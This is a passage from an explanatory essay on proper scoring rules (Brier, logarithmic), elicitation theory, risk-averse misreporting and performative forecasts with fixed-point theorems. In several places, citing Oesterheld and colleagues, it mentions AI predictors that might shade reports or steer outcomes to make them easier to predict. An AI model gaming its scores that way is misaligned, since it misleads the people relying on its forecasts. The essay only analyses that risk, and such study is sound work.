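# Whether reporting a probability under a proper scoring rule is choosing an action

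## Proper scoring rules and what would make a report a choice

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a probability forecast a numerical score based on the outcome. Weather services and forecasting tournaments use scoring rules to grade forecasts, and economists use them to find out what people believe. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by stating the probability she actually holds, and strictly proper if any other statement gives her a lower expected score. The two most widely used rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, are strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open grades its users with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score.

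A forecaster who reports "70%" in return for a payment under a strictly proper scoring rule is acting for a reward, and she could have written another number. But honesty has the best expected score whatever she believes, so her belief alone seems to determine her report. Whether the report is a choice, in the sense that preferences lie behind it and different preferences would have led to a different number, depends on the assumptions behind the result that honesty scores best.

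### Credence, report and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A report is the probability a forecaster states. A forecaster is honest when her report equals her credence. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use the word in the same sense in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They apply it to AI systems as well as human experts, assuming that the systems have beliefs their reports can match.

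A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her reported probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which she said 30%, and on about 80% of the days for which she said 80%. Someone who reports the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but her forecasts don't show whether rain is more likely tomorrow than on any other day. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore describe the aim of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated.

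An honest forecaster can be badly calibrated. The meteorologist Glenn Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts made at the US Weather Bureau and found that it rained on only half of the occasions when forecasters gave a probability of 0.8 or more. The forecasters may have been honest but overconfident, or they may have exaggerated. We can't tell which from the table, because it lists their reports and the outcomes but not their credences. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes consistency, the match between a forecaster's judgment and her forecast, from quality, the match between forecasts and observations, and value, the benefit that users get from acting on forecasts. Honesty is what Murphy calls consistency, and it is the hardest of the three to observe.

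### How the rules work

Brier (1950) proposed his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to discourage forecasters from choosing their reports for the effect on their grades. He complained that the grading schemes of his day tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since working out how a forecast would affect the grade was often easier than analysing the weather. He wanted a scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, and he thought one was possible for probability forecasts.

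For a yes-or-no event, let p be the reported probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier loss is the squared gap, (p − y)², and lower is better. (Brier's own formula also adds the squared gap for the event not happening, so his figures are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.) The logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that developers train large language models on this same loss, under the name cross-entropy loss. Some writers maximise scores instead of minimising losses, and a score here is minus a loss.

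Suppose the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7. If she reports 0.6, her Brier loss is 0.4² if it rains and 0.6² if it doesn't, so her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22. The table gives her expected loss for this and other reports. Its last column uses a rule that looks just as reasonable, in which the loss is the absolute difference between report and outcome rather than its square.

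| Report, with credence 0.7 | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.639 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under the Brier and logarithmic rules, the honest report of 0.7 has the lowest expected loss. Under the plain gap, the best report is 1, as it would be for any credence above one half. The economist P. J. Healy calls this the linear scoring rule in his lecture slides (Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*) and uses it as an example of an improper rule. Brier warned that a forecaster who tried to beat his rule by reporting only zeros and ones beyond his skill would be "fooling nobody but himself", but under the plain gap those extreme reports would minimize the forecaster's expected loss.

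The general case takes one line of algebra. With credence q and report p, the expected Brier loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term (p − q)² is the expected penalty for misreporting. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. The penalty is small near the honest report. A report that is off by 0.1 has an expected penalty of 0.01, and one off by 0.01 has an expected penalty of 0.0001. A forecaster with some other reason to shade her report may therefore accept the penalty.

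The term q(1 − q) is an honest forecaster's expected loss. It is 0.25 when q = 0.5, 0.21 when q = 0.7 and 0.09 when q = 0.9, so honest forecasters score better on more predictable events. The difference between an even chance and a 90% chance is 0.16, sixteen times the expected loss added by misreporting by 0.1. In his course notes *Convexity and incentive design*, the economist K. C. Border illustrates the point with the television weatherman in the film *L.A. Story*, who could forecast days in advance because the weather in Los Angeles was always fine. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores across places or seasons confuses the intrinsic predictability of the weather with the skill of the forecaster. Meteorologists correct for this with skill scores, which rescale a forecaster's average score against that of a reference such as the long-run frequency. Skill scores are in general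 improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier version the gain from misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

Every proper rule has the same structure underneath. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with credence q. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some badly behaved cases, a rule for yes-or-no events is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex (its graph curves upward like a bowl) and the score takes the form

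S(p, y) = G(p) + G′(p)(y − p),

where G′(p) is the slope of G at p. In words, a report of p selects the tangent line that touches the curve at p. If the event happens, the forecaster receives the height of that line at 1, and if not, its height at 0. Her expected score is then the height of the line at her own credence q. Since a convex curve lies above all of its tangents except where they touch it, she does best with the tangent that touches at q, and she selects it by reporting q. For the Brier rule G(q) is −q(1 − q). For the logarithmic rule it is q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q), the negative of what information theorists call entropy.

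The bowl need not be symmetric. One of Healy's examples has G(q) = ½(1 + q²), which rises from 0.5 when the event is impossible to 1 when it is certain. That rule is strictly proper, but a forecaster paid by it is better off when the event happens. Waghmare and Ziegel treat two rules as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the outcome alone, or by a positive multiple. An employer could therefore add a $1,000 bonus for rain to any proper payment without changing the best report for a forecaster who maximises expected money. She would gain from the rain but have no reason to misreport its probability.

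### McCarthy's assumption

In a short 1956 paper, the computer scientist John McCarthy explained why these preferences about the event are harmless. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, that paper was the first clear statement of what it means for a rule to be proper. It also stated the link with convex functions, without a proof. McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, and the payment has to motivate him to reveal his actual subjective probabilities. McCarthy also wanted the weatherman to carry out, at his own expense, whatever experiments the client would have wanted. McCarthy's solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather, so the ideal forecaster would own a business that depended on the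 weather he was forecasting.

This was safe because McCarthy assumed that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). The principal is the person who asks for the forecast and pays for it. Under this assumption, q is the same whatever the forecaster reports, so the term q(1 − q) and the expected value of any bonus for rain are constants. The misreporting penalty is the only term she can reduce by changing her report.

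If her report can affect the event, q depends on p and none of this follows. Nearly every difficulty about whether a forecast is a choice arises in this case. Boeken and colleagues observe that most work on scoring rules keeps McCarthy's assumption that the report has no such effect, but they drop it. Oesterheld and colleagues also drop it, and one of their worries is that forecasters will have an incentive to bring about outcomes that are easier to predict.

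The honesty result also assumes, as Border's notes state, that the expert cares only about his expected score. This excludes risk aversion and caring about what other people do with the forecast. A forecaster who cannot change whether it rains can still change how many families cancel a picnic. If she cares about the picnics, a misreporting penalty of 0.01 may not be enough to make her report her credence. In that case, the honesty result fails even though McCarthy's assumption is true.

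### Four things that a stated probability can involve

Suppose a newspaper asks an analyst for the probability of a run on a bank, and readers may withdraw their money when they see her answer. Oesterheld and colleagues use a version of this case in which the forecaster is an AI. At least four things could be happening when she answers 0.7.

The evidence about the bank has left her 70% confident that there will be a run. Ordinarily, she does not choose a credence like this. If someone offered her money to be 20% confident instead, she could say that she was, but she could not simply adopt the belief.

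She states her credence. Speaking is an act, and she could have refused or lied. But if she says 0.7 only because somebody asked and that is what she thinks, the number comes from her credence, and her preferences explain only her willingness to answer. She would still say 0.7 if the newspaper changed how it grades her.

She may instead compare the possible reports and give the one with the highest expected score. If readers ignore her and the newspaper uses the Brier rule, she again reports 0.7. If the newspaper switched to the plain gap, she would report 1. If readers do react, she will take their reaction into account as far as it affects her score, and she may choose a report that makes the run more predictable. A score preference is a preference for higher scores, whatever outcomes produce them.

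Or she may pick the statement for its effect on the world. For example, she may want the bank to survive and give whatever number she expects to keep depositors calm, even if that lowers her score. Her wish for the bank to survive is an outcome preference, a preference about what happens apart from its effect on her score.

A single report of 0.7 is compatible with all four descriptions, which differ in what would have changed the number. New evidence about the bank would change an honest statement. If the forecaster picks her report for the score, a new grading rule changes it, and news about how readers respond can change it too, but only if it affects her score. If she has a preference about the outcome, she responds to what readers will do even when her score is the same either way. In this sense, a report is a choice to the extent that it depends on the forecaster's rewards or on the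 report's consequences, beyond what she believes.

Each kind of evidence addresses a different part of the question. Elicitation theory, the study of payments that reveal beliefs, treats each report as a bet chosen from a menu, which defines exactly what picking a report for its score involves. Proofs about forecasts that alter the events they predict can establish whether any report would still be correct once announced, and how far the best-scoring report is from one that would. These proofs assume a forecaster who maximises her score, and cannot show that a particular person or machine does so. Thought experiments examine the credence itself, using cases where believing something helps to make it true. The arguments about AI systems trained only to predict concern which of the four descriptions such systems would fit, and the proposed designs aim to remove whatever a system could gain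 by picking its report for the score. Experiments on people and on trained models come closest to a direct test, because the experimenter can change the reward or the stake, keep the evidence the same and see whether the reported probability changes. The public record can show that a forecast changed an event, but it rarely contains the forecaster's credence, so it is much weaker evidence about why she gave the number she did.

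## Elicitation theory: a report as a pick from a menu of bets

We can't observe a credence directly, but we can observe which bets a person accepts. In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey used this to define a degree of belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it" (quoted in Elliott 2019, *Betting against the Zen Monk*). Elicitation theory developed from that idea and treats a reported probability as a bet the forecaster has selected.

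### Betting prices as degrees of belief

Elliott explains the idea with a ticket that pays $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who is unsure about the event will like the ticket less than a certain dollar and more than nothing. Her credence is the ticket's position between the two. If U measures how much she values something, then

credence = [U(ticket) − U($0)] / [U($1) − U($0)].

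If she values the ticket two thirds of the way from nothing to a dollar, her credence is 2/3. Ramsey showed how to construct U from her preferences without measuring her beliefs first, so this definition is not circular.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti used prices to measure credences. If a person would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 70 cents, her credence is 0.7. He also gave a reason why such prices should obey the laws of probability. Suppose she values a ticket on rain at 70 cents and a ticket on no rain at 40 cents. A bookmaker can sell her both for $1.10. Exactly one will pay a dollar, so she loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

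Someone asked for a price has a reason to name a low one if they expect to buy and a high one if they expect to sell. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem by fixing the terms of every bet in advance and letting the forecaster choose one.

### Savage's menu

In a 1971 paper, the statistician L. J. Savage worked out the general theory of using menus of bets to elicit personal probabilities. Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019), in *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, describe a scoring rule as a menu of payoffs that depend on the event, with one item for each belief a person might hold. They point out that the forecaster could choose a payoff, perhaps without ever thinking in probabilities, and the experimenter could infer her belief from that choice without asking for it.

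Here is part of the menu for the Brier rule. The last column shows how much better off the forecaster is if the event happens than if it doesn't.

| Report | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it does not | Advantage if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | +0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | +0.40 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 |

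The menu can be drawn as a graph with credence on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and expected score (the negative of expected loss) on the vertical axis. Each item is a straight line. The line for a report of 0.7 rises from −0.49 at credence 0 to −0.09 at credence 1. The line for 0.6 is flatter, running from −0.36 to −0.16. The two cross at a credence of 0.65, with the 0.6 line higher to the left and the 0.7 line higher to the right. If we draw a line for every possible report, their upper edge is the curve G from the previous section, and a forecaster should pick the line that touches G at her credence. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier 2011) draws the same picture for proper rules in general.

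The crossing points also determine how precisely a pick reveals a forecaster's credence. If the menu had bets only for multiples of 0.1, she would pick 0.7 for any credence between 0.65 and 0.75. Her pick reveals her exact credence only because the full menu has a bet for every probability.

The Brier menu is equivalent to a shop that sells de Finetti's tickets at a rising price. The forecaster starts from a report of 0 and buys tickets as the price climbs from 0 towards $1, at a rate of two tickets for each dollar of increase. If she stops at 70 cents, she has bought 1.4 tickets for 49 cents, which changes her payoffs exactly as moving her report from 0 to 0.7 would. She should buy until the price reaches her credence. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, use the same device for an adviser who buys shares in a client's project, and infer what he thinks a share is worth from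 the price at which he stops.

### The stake a report creates

A forecaster who reports 0.7 under the Brier rule loses 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Even if she had no stake in the event before reporting, she is now 0.40 better off if it happens. If she had reported 0.3, she would have been 0.40 better off if it didn't. Only a report of 0.5 makes her loss the same either way.

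Every strictly proper rule gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, except possibly at one report. The forecaster's advantage from the event happening is the slope of the tangent line, G′(p), which increases with p. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) states Savage's theorem in a form that also allows a payment that depends only on the outcome, such as a bonus for rain. This payment changes the advantage by the same amount for every report, so the advantage can still be zero for at most one. If a rule gave the forecaster no stake at any report, the slope would have to be constant. Every report would then earn the same score, and the forecaster would have no reason to prefer the honest one.

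Once a forecaster has reported under a proper scoring rule, she therefore has a stake in what happens. This stake is harmless under McCarthy's assumption that she can't influence the event, but if she can, it gives her a reason to make her forecast come true.

### Forecasters who can act on the event

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) study this problem in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. Their examples are a market on terrorist attacks, which might encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product release, which might encourage sabotage. Boutilier describes their forecasters as people who report first, can then change the probabilities, and care only about their payoff. Shi and colleagues call a mechanism principal-aligned if it never gives a forecaster a reason to act against the interests of the principal who pays for the forecast, and characterise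 all the proper scoring rules with this property.

Such a rule can work as follows for a yes-or-no event. Suppose a company wants a product to ship, and an engineer has reported a probability of 0.2 under the Brier rule. She loses 0.64 if it ships and 0.04 if it doesn't, so her score is 0.60 better if the release fails. The company can add a bonus of 1 to her score if the product ships. For a report of p, this changes her advantage from shipping from 2p − 1 to 2p, which is never negative. The bonus removes her incentive to sabotage the release without changing which report is best for a given chance of shipping.

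The company has to pay for that bonus. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a principal-aligned mechanism with n forecasters costs on the order of n times as much as one that is not aligned. The usual design of prediction markets suggests why. Each trader who changes the market's probability receives the score of the new probability and pays the score of the old one, so the sponsor pays only for the final forecast. Under the Brier rule, a trader who lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6 ends up 0.40 better off if the product fails than if it succeeds. A bonus built into the scoring rule would cancel when the market subtracts the old score from the new one, so the sponsor would have to give each trader a separate bonus.

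Bacon and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a worker and a manager who predict when a task will be finished, where the worker controls how hard he works. Suppose the prediction is eight days and he could finish in five. If his penalty is the squared error, he loses 9 points by finishing in five days and none by wasting three more. A penalty for elapsed time fixes this if it is steep enough to outweigh any gain from matching the prediction. If no task can take longer than ten days, one suitable score is −20x + 2xr − r², where x is the actual time and r the predicted time. With a prediction of eight days, each extra day lowers the worker's score by 4 points. His best prediction is still the time he expects to take.

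How much the stake matters in practice depends on what else the forecaster has to gain or lose. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, model two employees who choose each week whether to work hard on a project while trading on its success. When effort itself brings a gain or loss within a certain range, both employees report truthfully and work as hard as they would have without the market. When it brings neither, they may slack and misreport. This is reassuring for ordinary offices, where idleness usually has consequences, but less so for people who can change the outcome unseen and at little loss to themselves.

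### When the pick is not the credence

Even a forecaster with no influence on the event may pick a bet that doesn't match her credence. The tangent argument assumes that she wants the highest expected score, and so values an extra dollar the same whatever happens and however much she already has.

This assumption fails for risk-averse forecasters. The bets on the menu differ in risk, and under the Brier rule the safe one is a report of 0.5, which gives a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Chambers and colleagues show that as a forecaster becomes more risk-averse, her report moves from her credence towards the safe bet. A forecaster who cares only about the worst case ignores her credence and reports 0.5. Risk-seeking forecasters move in the opposite direction, and *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* cites a 1970 result by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy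 that they report very sharp probabilities.

De Finetti thought that small payments would solve the problem, since almost everyone is effectively risk-neutral when gambling over a few cents. Kadane and Winkler (1987) replied in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation* that the forecaster's fortune, apart from the payments, must also be independent of the event.

Consider a fruit grower whose credence in a frost tonight is 0.3. A frost would cost her L dollars, and she can do nothing to prevent it. A newspaper pays her a fixed fee for a forecast, minus K dollars times her Brier loss. Suppose she values a fortune of x dollars at −e^(−αx), a standard formula for risk aversion in which a larger α means more caution. Setting the derivative of her expected utility to zero gives the odds she should report:

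p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × e^(αL) × e^(αK(1 − 2p)).

Two factors multiply the odds implied by her credence, q/(1 − q): one for her loss in a frost and one for the riskiness of the payment itself. If α is zero, both factors are 1 and she reports q. If a frost would cost her $100,000, and α is set so that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her after a frost as without one, her best reports are as follows.

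| | K = $100 | K = $144,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Frost costs her nothing | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Frost costs her $100,000 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

With the small payment, risk aversion alone has no visible effect on her report, as de Finetti expected. Her stake in the orchard raises it from 0.30 to 0.46, because a higher report works as insurance. Compared with an honest report, it leaves her about $20 better off if there is a frost and $12 worse off if there isn't. At her credence this costs her $2.56 on average, which she accepts because the $20 would arrive when she needs it. A grower who stood to gain from a frost would report a probability below her credence. The newspaper's readers would see 46% and think she considers frost much more likely than she does.

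If the newspaper knew her losses and her attitude to risk, it could work out her credence of 0.30 from her report of 0.46. Chambers and colleagues show how to recover credences in this way for two common families of preferences. The newspaper couldn't do this from the report alone, because a grower with a credence of 0.46 and no orchard would also report 0.46.

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler 1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) compares scoring rules with two other ways of eliciting probabilities, promissory notes and lotteries. In a lottery procedure, the forecaster states the known chance of winning a prize that she would find as attractive as winning the same prize if the event happens. Her attitude to risk doesn't affect her answer, because she either wins the prize or doesn't. The lottery therefore elicits her true credence,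 provided she has no stake in the event. If she does have a stake, all three procedures can fail, because a prize that arrives together with a frost is worth more to the grower than one that arrives at random.

The article's most extreme results come from an example with a market at equilibrium. A risk-averse trader has a credence of 0.7 in an event and can buy tickets on it at 50 cents each. She buys until she has so much at stake that one more ticket is worth only 50 cents to her. If someone then offers her a small payment under a proper scoring rule, her best report is 0.5, the market price. Traders with credences of 0.6 and 0.9 would buy different numbers of tickets but would also report 0.5.

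### Money whose value depends on the event

The grower's money is worth more after a frost because she has less of it. The value of money can also depend on the event directly. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance of a devaluation that would halve what a peso buys, and all payments are made afterwards. Her fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the devaluation happens is 50 cents. Her fair price for a ticket that pays one peso if it happens is a third of a peso, because any pesos she wins will have lost half their value. For a ticket that pays one peso if it doesn't happen, her fair price is two thirds of a peso. Her peso prices add up to 1, so no one can make a Dutch book against her, but they don't match her credence.

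In *When Fair Betting Odds are not Degrees of Belief* (1990), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane use such state-dependent values to argue that the methods of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage all fail to measure credence. Choices depend on a credence multiplied by a value. If we double someone's credence in one state of the world relative to another, and halve how much she cares about payoffs in that state, every bet is exactly as attractive to her as before. With the peso we can switch to dollars. But when a man bets on whether he will survive the year, no currency is sure to be worth the same to him dead as alive, so we can't work out from his bets alone how likely he thinks he is to die.

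### Credences without preferences

One response is that bets are only imperfect evidence of credences, which are not themselves dispositions to bet. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek defended this view in 2007 with the case of a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2, but no bet attracts him because he is indifferent among all things. They argued that if such a monk is even conceivable, no account that ties degrees of belief to preferences by definition can be right.

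Elliott defends the tie between belief and preference, but he doesn't deny that the monk is possible. He agrees that the case refutes any theory on which a person's credences are nothing more than her preferences at the time, though he doubts that many people ever held such a theory. A functionalist, who identifies mental states by their typical causes and effects, can say that the monk's state is a credence because of what such states normally do in combination with preferences, even if it doesn't do that in him. Elliott adds that the link to preferences helps to explain why credences have numbers at all. If raising a credence from 0.5 to 0.6 had no systematic connection to valuing a ticket more highly, it would be hard to say what made 0.6 the stronger belief.

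The functionalist reply seems to succeed, but even if a credence is partly a disposition to pick a report, holding a credence and picking a report are different things. On either view, the monk can be 70% confident without picking anything, and Chambers and colleagues allow for people who pick from the menu without having any probability in mind.

Stating a credence is an act, but as with the bank analyst, it need not involve picking from the menu. If the grower were neutral to risk and had no orchard, a sincere statement and a calculated pick would both be 0.30, so we couldn't tell them apart. When conditions allow a scoring rule to reveal a credence, then, the report can't show whether the forecaster chose it for the payment. With the orchard at stake, the sincere grower still says 0.30, while the calculating one says 0.46.

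Sincerity may rest on a preference. A grower who dislikes lying might refuse to misreport for insurance worth a few dollars, but do it for insurance that would save her farm. Her report would then depend solely on her credence only when the stakes were small, and how far it is a choice would depend on how large a benefit it takes to make her change the number.

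## Existence proofs: whether a public forecast can be correct

Whether it freezes tonight doesn't depend on what the fruit grower tells the newspaper, so she can always be sincere by stating her credence. The bank analyst may not be able to do the same, because her readers may withdraw their money when they see her number. Suppose she plans to print 0.1 but expects that number to calm depositors enough to make the chance of a run only 0.05. If she prints 0.05 instead, readers will react to that number, and the chance may change again. She can be sincere only if some number will still be right after her readers have reacted to it.

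A forecast is performative if announcing it changes the probability of the event it is about. The reaction function f gives the probability f(p) that the event has once the forecaster has reported p. A fixed point is a report p with f(p) = p, which is still correct after its announcement. A forecaster who knows f can be honest only by reporting a fixed point, because her credence when she announces p is f(p). Economists and sociologists argued for decades about whether fixed points exist, mostly for forecasts of prices and vote shares, but the same mathematics applies to probabilities.

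### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that many of his contemporaries hoped to chart the course of the economy with new statistical methods. Morgenstern replied that any forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and invalidated the forecast. He thought forecasts of natural events did not have this problem.

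An economist who corrects her forecast for the public's reaction seems to face an endless regress, because the public will then react to the corrected forecast. Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to travel to Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. If Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on.

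Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described forecasts that bring about what they predict. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, he imagined a flourishing bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin it. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false account of a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes the account true. He contrasted the bank's case with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. In a footnote he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes people's behaviour in a way that makes it false.

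Merton complained that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof that he was right from the start. The prophet is right in the sense that the forecast of collapse is correct once enough depositors have heard it, but a forecast that the bank would survive would also have been correct. Merton called the rumour false because the bank would have lasted for years without it. He was comparing the forecast with what would have happened if nobody had made it, whereas a fixed point only has to match what happens after the forecast is announced.

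### The proof

Herbert Simon's paper on elections and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, on prices, both answered Morgenstern's argument in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani accepted that a public prediction, unlike a private one, can affect events, and asked when it could come true anyway.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that their model describes the market for a typical commodity, where the price depends on suppliers' expectations, which depend on the forecast. For example, suppose that when farmers expect a price of P dollars, they plant an amount that brings the price to 12 − P/2 dollars. If they expect last year's price of $10, the price will be $7. An economist who worked this out and published $7 would be wrong, because farmers would plant less and the price would be $8.50. If she published $8, she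 would be correct, because 12 − 8/2 = 8.

A forecast p that satisfies f(p) = p exists whenever the reaction function f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. When the forecast is of a probability, f(p) lies between 0 and 1, so the gap f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. Because the gap is also continuous, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p.

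The argument can also be drawn in a square, with the report along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. The fixed points lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge must touch that diagonal if the pencil stays on the paper and inside the square.

A forecast may consist of several numbers, such as the vote shares of three parties. For this general case, the 1954 papers relied on a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. It states that if a finite-dimensional set is closed, bounded and convex, every continuous function from the set to itself has a fixed point. A set is closed if it includes its boundary, and convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The possible vote shares of three parties form a triangle, which meets these conditions. A ring is not convex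 because it has a hole, and rotating it slightly moves every point, so the rotation has no fixed point.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events already arise in private prediction. If an economist can predict what will happen when she keeps her forecast private, and also knows how people would respond to a published one, publishing adds no obstacle in principle.

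### Simon's election

Simon was interested in two ways that voters might respond to a published poll. In a bandwagon effect they move towards the candidate who is ahead, and in an underdog effect they move away from her. Suppose that 52% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast. If a pollster publishes a forecast of P%, let her share of the vote be

V = 52 + a(P − 50),

where a measures how strongly voters respond. It is positive for a bandwagon effect and negative for an underdog effect. Setting V equal to P gives the correct public forecast, 50 + 2/(1 − a).

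| Response | Vote if the pollster publishes 52% | Correct public forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon, a = 0.4 | 52.8% | 53.3% |
| None, a = 0 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Underdog, a = −0.4 | 51.2% | 51.4% |
| Strong underdog, a = −1.5 | 49.0% | 50.8% |

In the last row, the favourite would lose the election if the pollster published her private forecast, but she could publish 50.8% instead and be correct.

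The pollster could also look for the correct forecast by repeatedly replacing her forecast with the result it would produce. With the bandwagon effect, a first forecast of 52% leads to 52.8%, then 53.12%, and her forecasts approach 53.3%. With the strong underdog effect, they go from 52% to 49%, 53.5%, 46.75% and 56.9%, and the swings grow until her forecasts alternate between 0% and 100%. Morgenstern's regress never ends here, but the correct forecast of 50.8% still exists, and she can find it by solving one equation.

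The philosopher Roger Buck missed this distinction in a 1963 article. He thought the theorem required the series of corrections to converge, so that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood the theorem, though they called the mistake tempting.

### Reactions that jump

Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which a government imposes social distancing only if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 0.5. In this simplified case, distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens. Any report above 0.5 therefore makes the probability 0, and any report of 0.5 or less makes it 1, so the graph of f jumps over the diagonal without touching it. An epidemiologist who knows this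 can't make an honest public forecast, because she will disbelieve any probability she states.

The fixed point returns if the government's response is slightly gradual. Suppose the chance that the government acts rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the report goes from 0.49 to 0.51. The probability of an outbreak then falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the same range, and a report of 0.5 is correct. But this is of little practical use. An outbreak is certain if the epidemiologist reports 0.49 and won't happen if she reports 0.51, so she would have to know the government's habits very precisely to find the correct report. That report would also leave the decision about distancing to chance.

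Boeken and colleagues suggest a better solution, asking for two forecasts, one for each action the government might take. The correct forecasts are 0 with distancing and 1 without it. Both remain correct whatever the government decides, because the forecast affects the outbreak only through that decision.

### Whole votes and real reactions

In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon was wrong to use continuous variables for an election. Votes come in whole numbers, so a vote share can't pass smoothly through every value. The cosmologist John Barrow repeated the objection in a 1998 letter defending his book *Impossibility*, arguing that Brouwer's theorem can't be applied to discrete things such as choices. They are clearly right in the extreme case where the electorate is one contrarian who always does the opposite of what the pollster predicts, since no prediction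 of his vote can be correct.

Simon replied to Aubert in 1982 and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). We can work out how much the objection matters for a large electorate. Suppose there are a million voters, and changing the published forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than ten votes. If the pollster publishes a count of zero, the result can't be lower than her forecast, and if she publishes a million, it can't be higher. So there must be two consecutive counts where publishing the lower one gives a result at or above the forecast, and publishing the higher one gives a result below it. Since the two results differ by at most ten votes, the lower count is within ten votes of the result it produces. So even if no exactly correct forecast exists, there is one with an error of at most 0.001 percentage points.

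Forecasting the probability of an event avoids the problem of whole numbers, because the probability can take any value between 0 and 1 even though the event either happens or doesn't. The remaining question is whether the probability jumps as the report changes.

The outcome may jump as the forecast changes, even when many people are involved. Suppose a small party needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament, and supporters of its larger ally are willing to help it get in. If the published forecast is below 5%, they vote for it and it gets 6%. If the forecast is 5% or more, they vote for their own party and the small party gets 4%. No public forecast of its vote is correct, however large the electorate. Henshel (1995), in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, criticised the theorem from the standpoint of social psychology. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023), in *Epistemic Limits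 of Empirical Finance*, cite him for the view that continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the theorem rarely applies.

Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could establish even what is possible in society. A second critique of Simon, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, argued similarly that his proof depends less on mathematics than on assumptions about society. This seems correct, but it does not invalidate the theorem. Morgenstern had claimed that reactions to a forecast necessarily invalidate it, and a single consistent example, such as the $8 price, refutes that. Whether a correct public forecast exists for a particular electorate or market is an empirical question that depends on how people there react.

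### When markets produce the reaction

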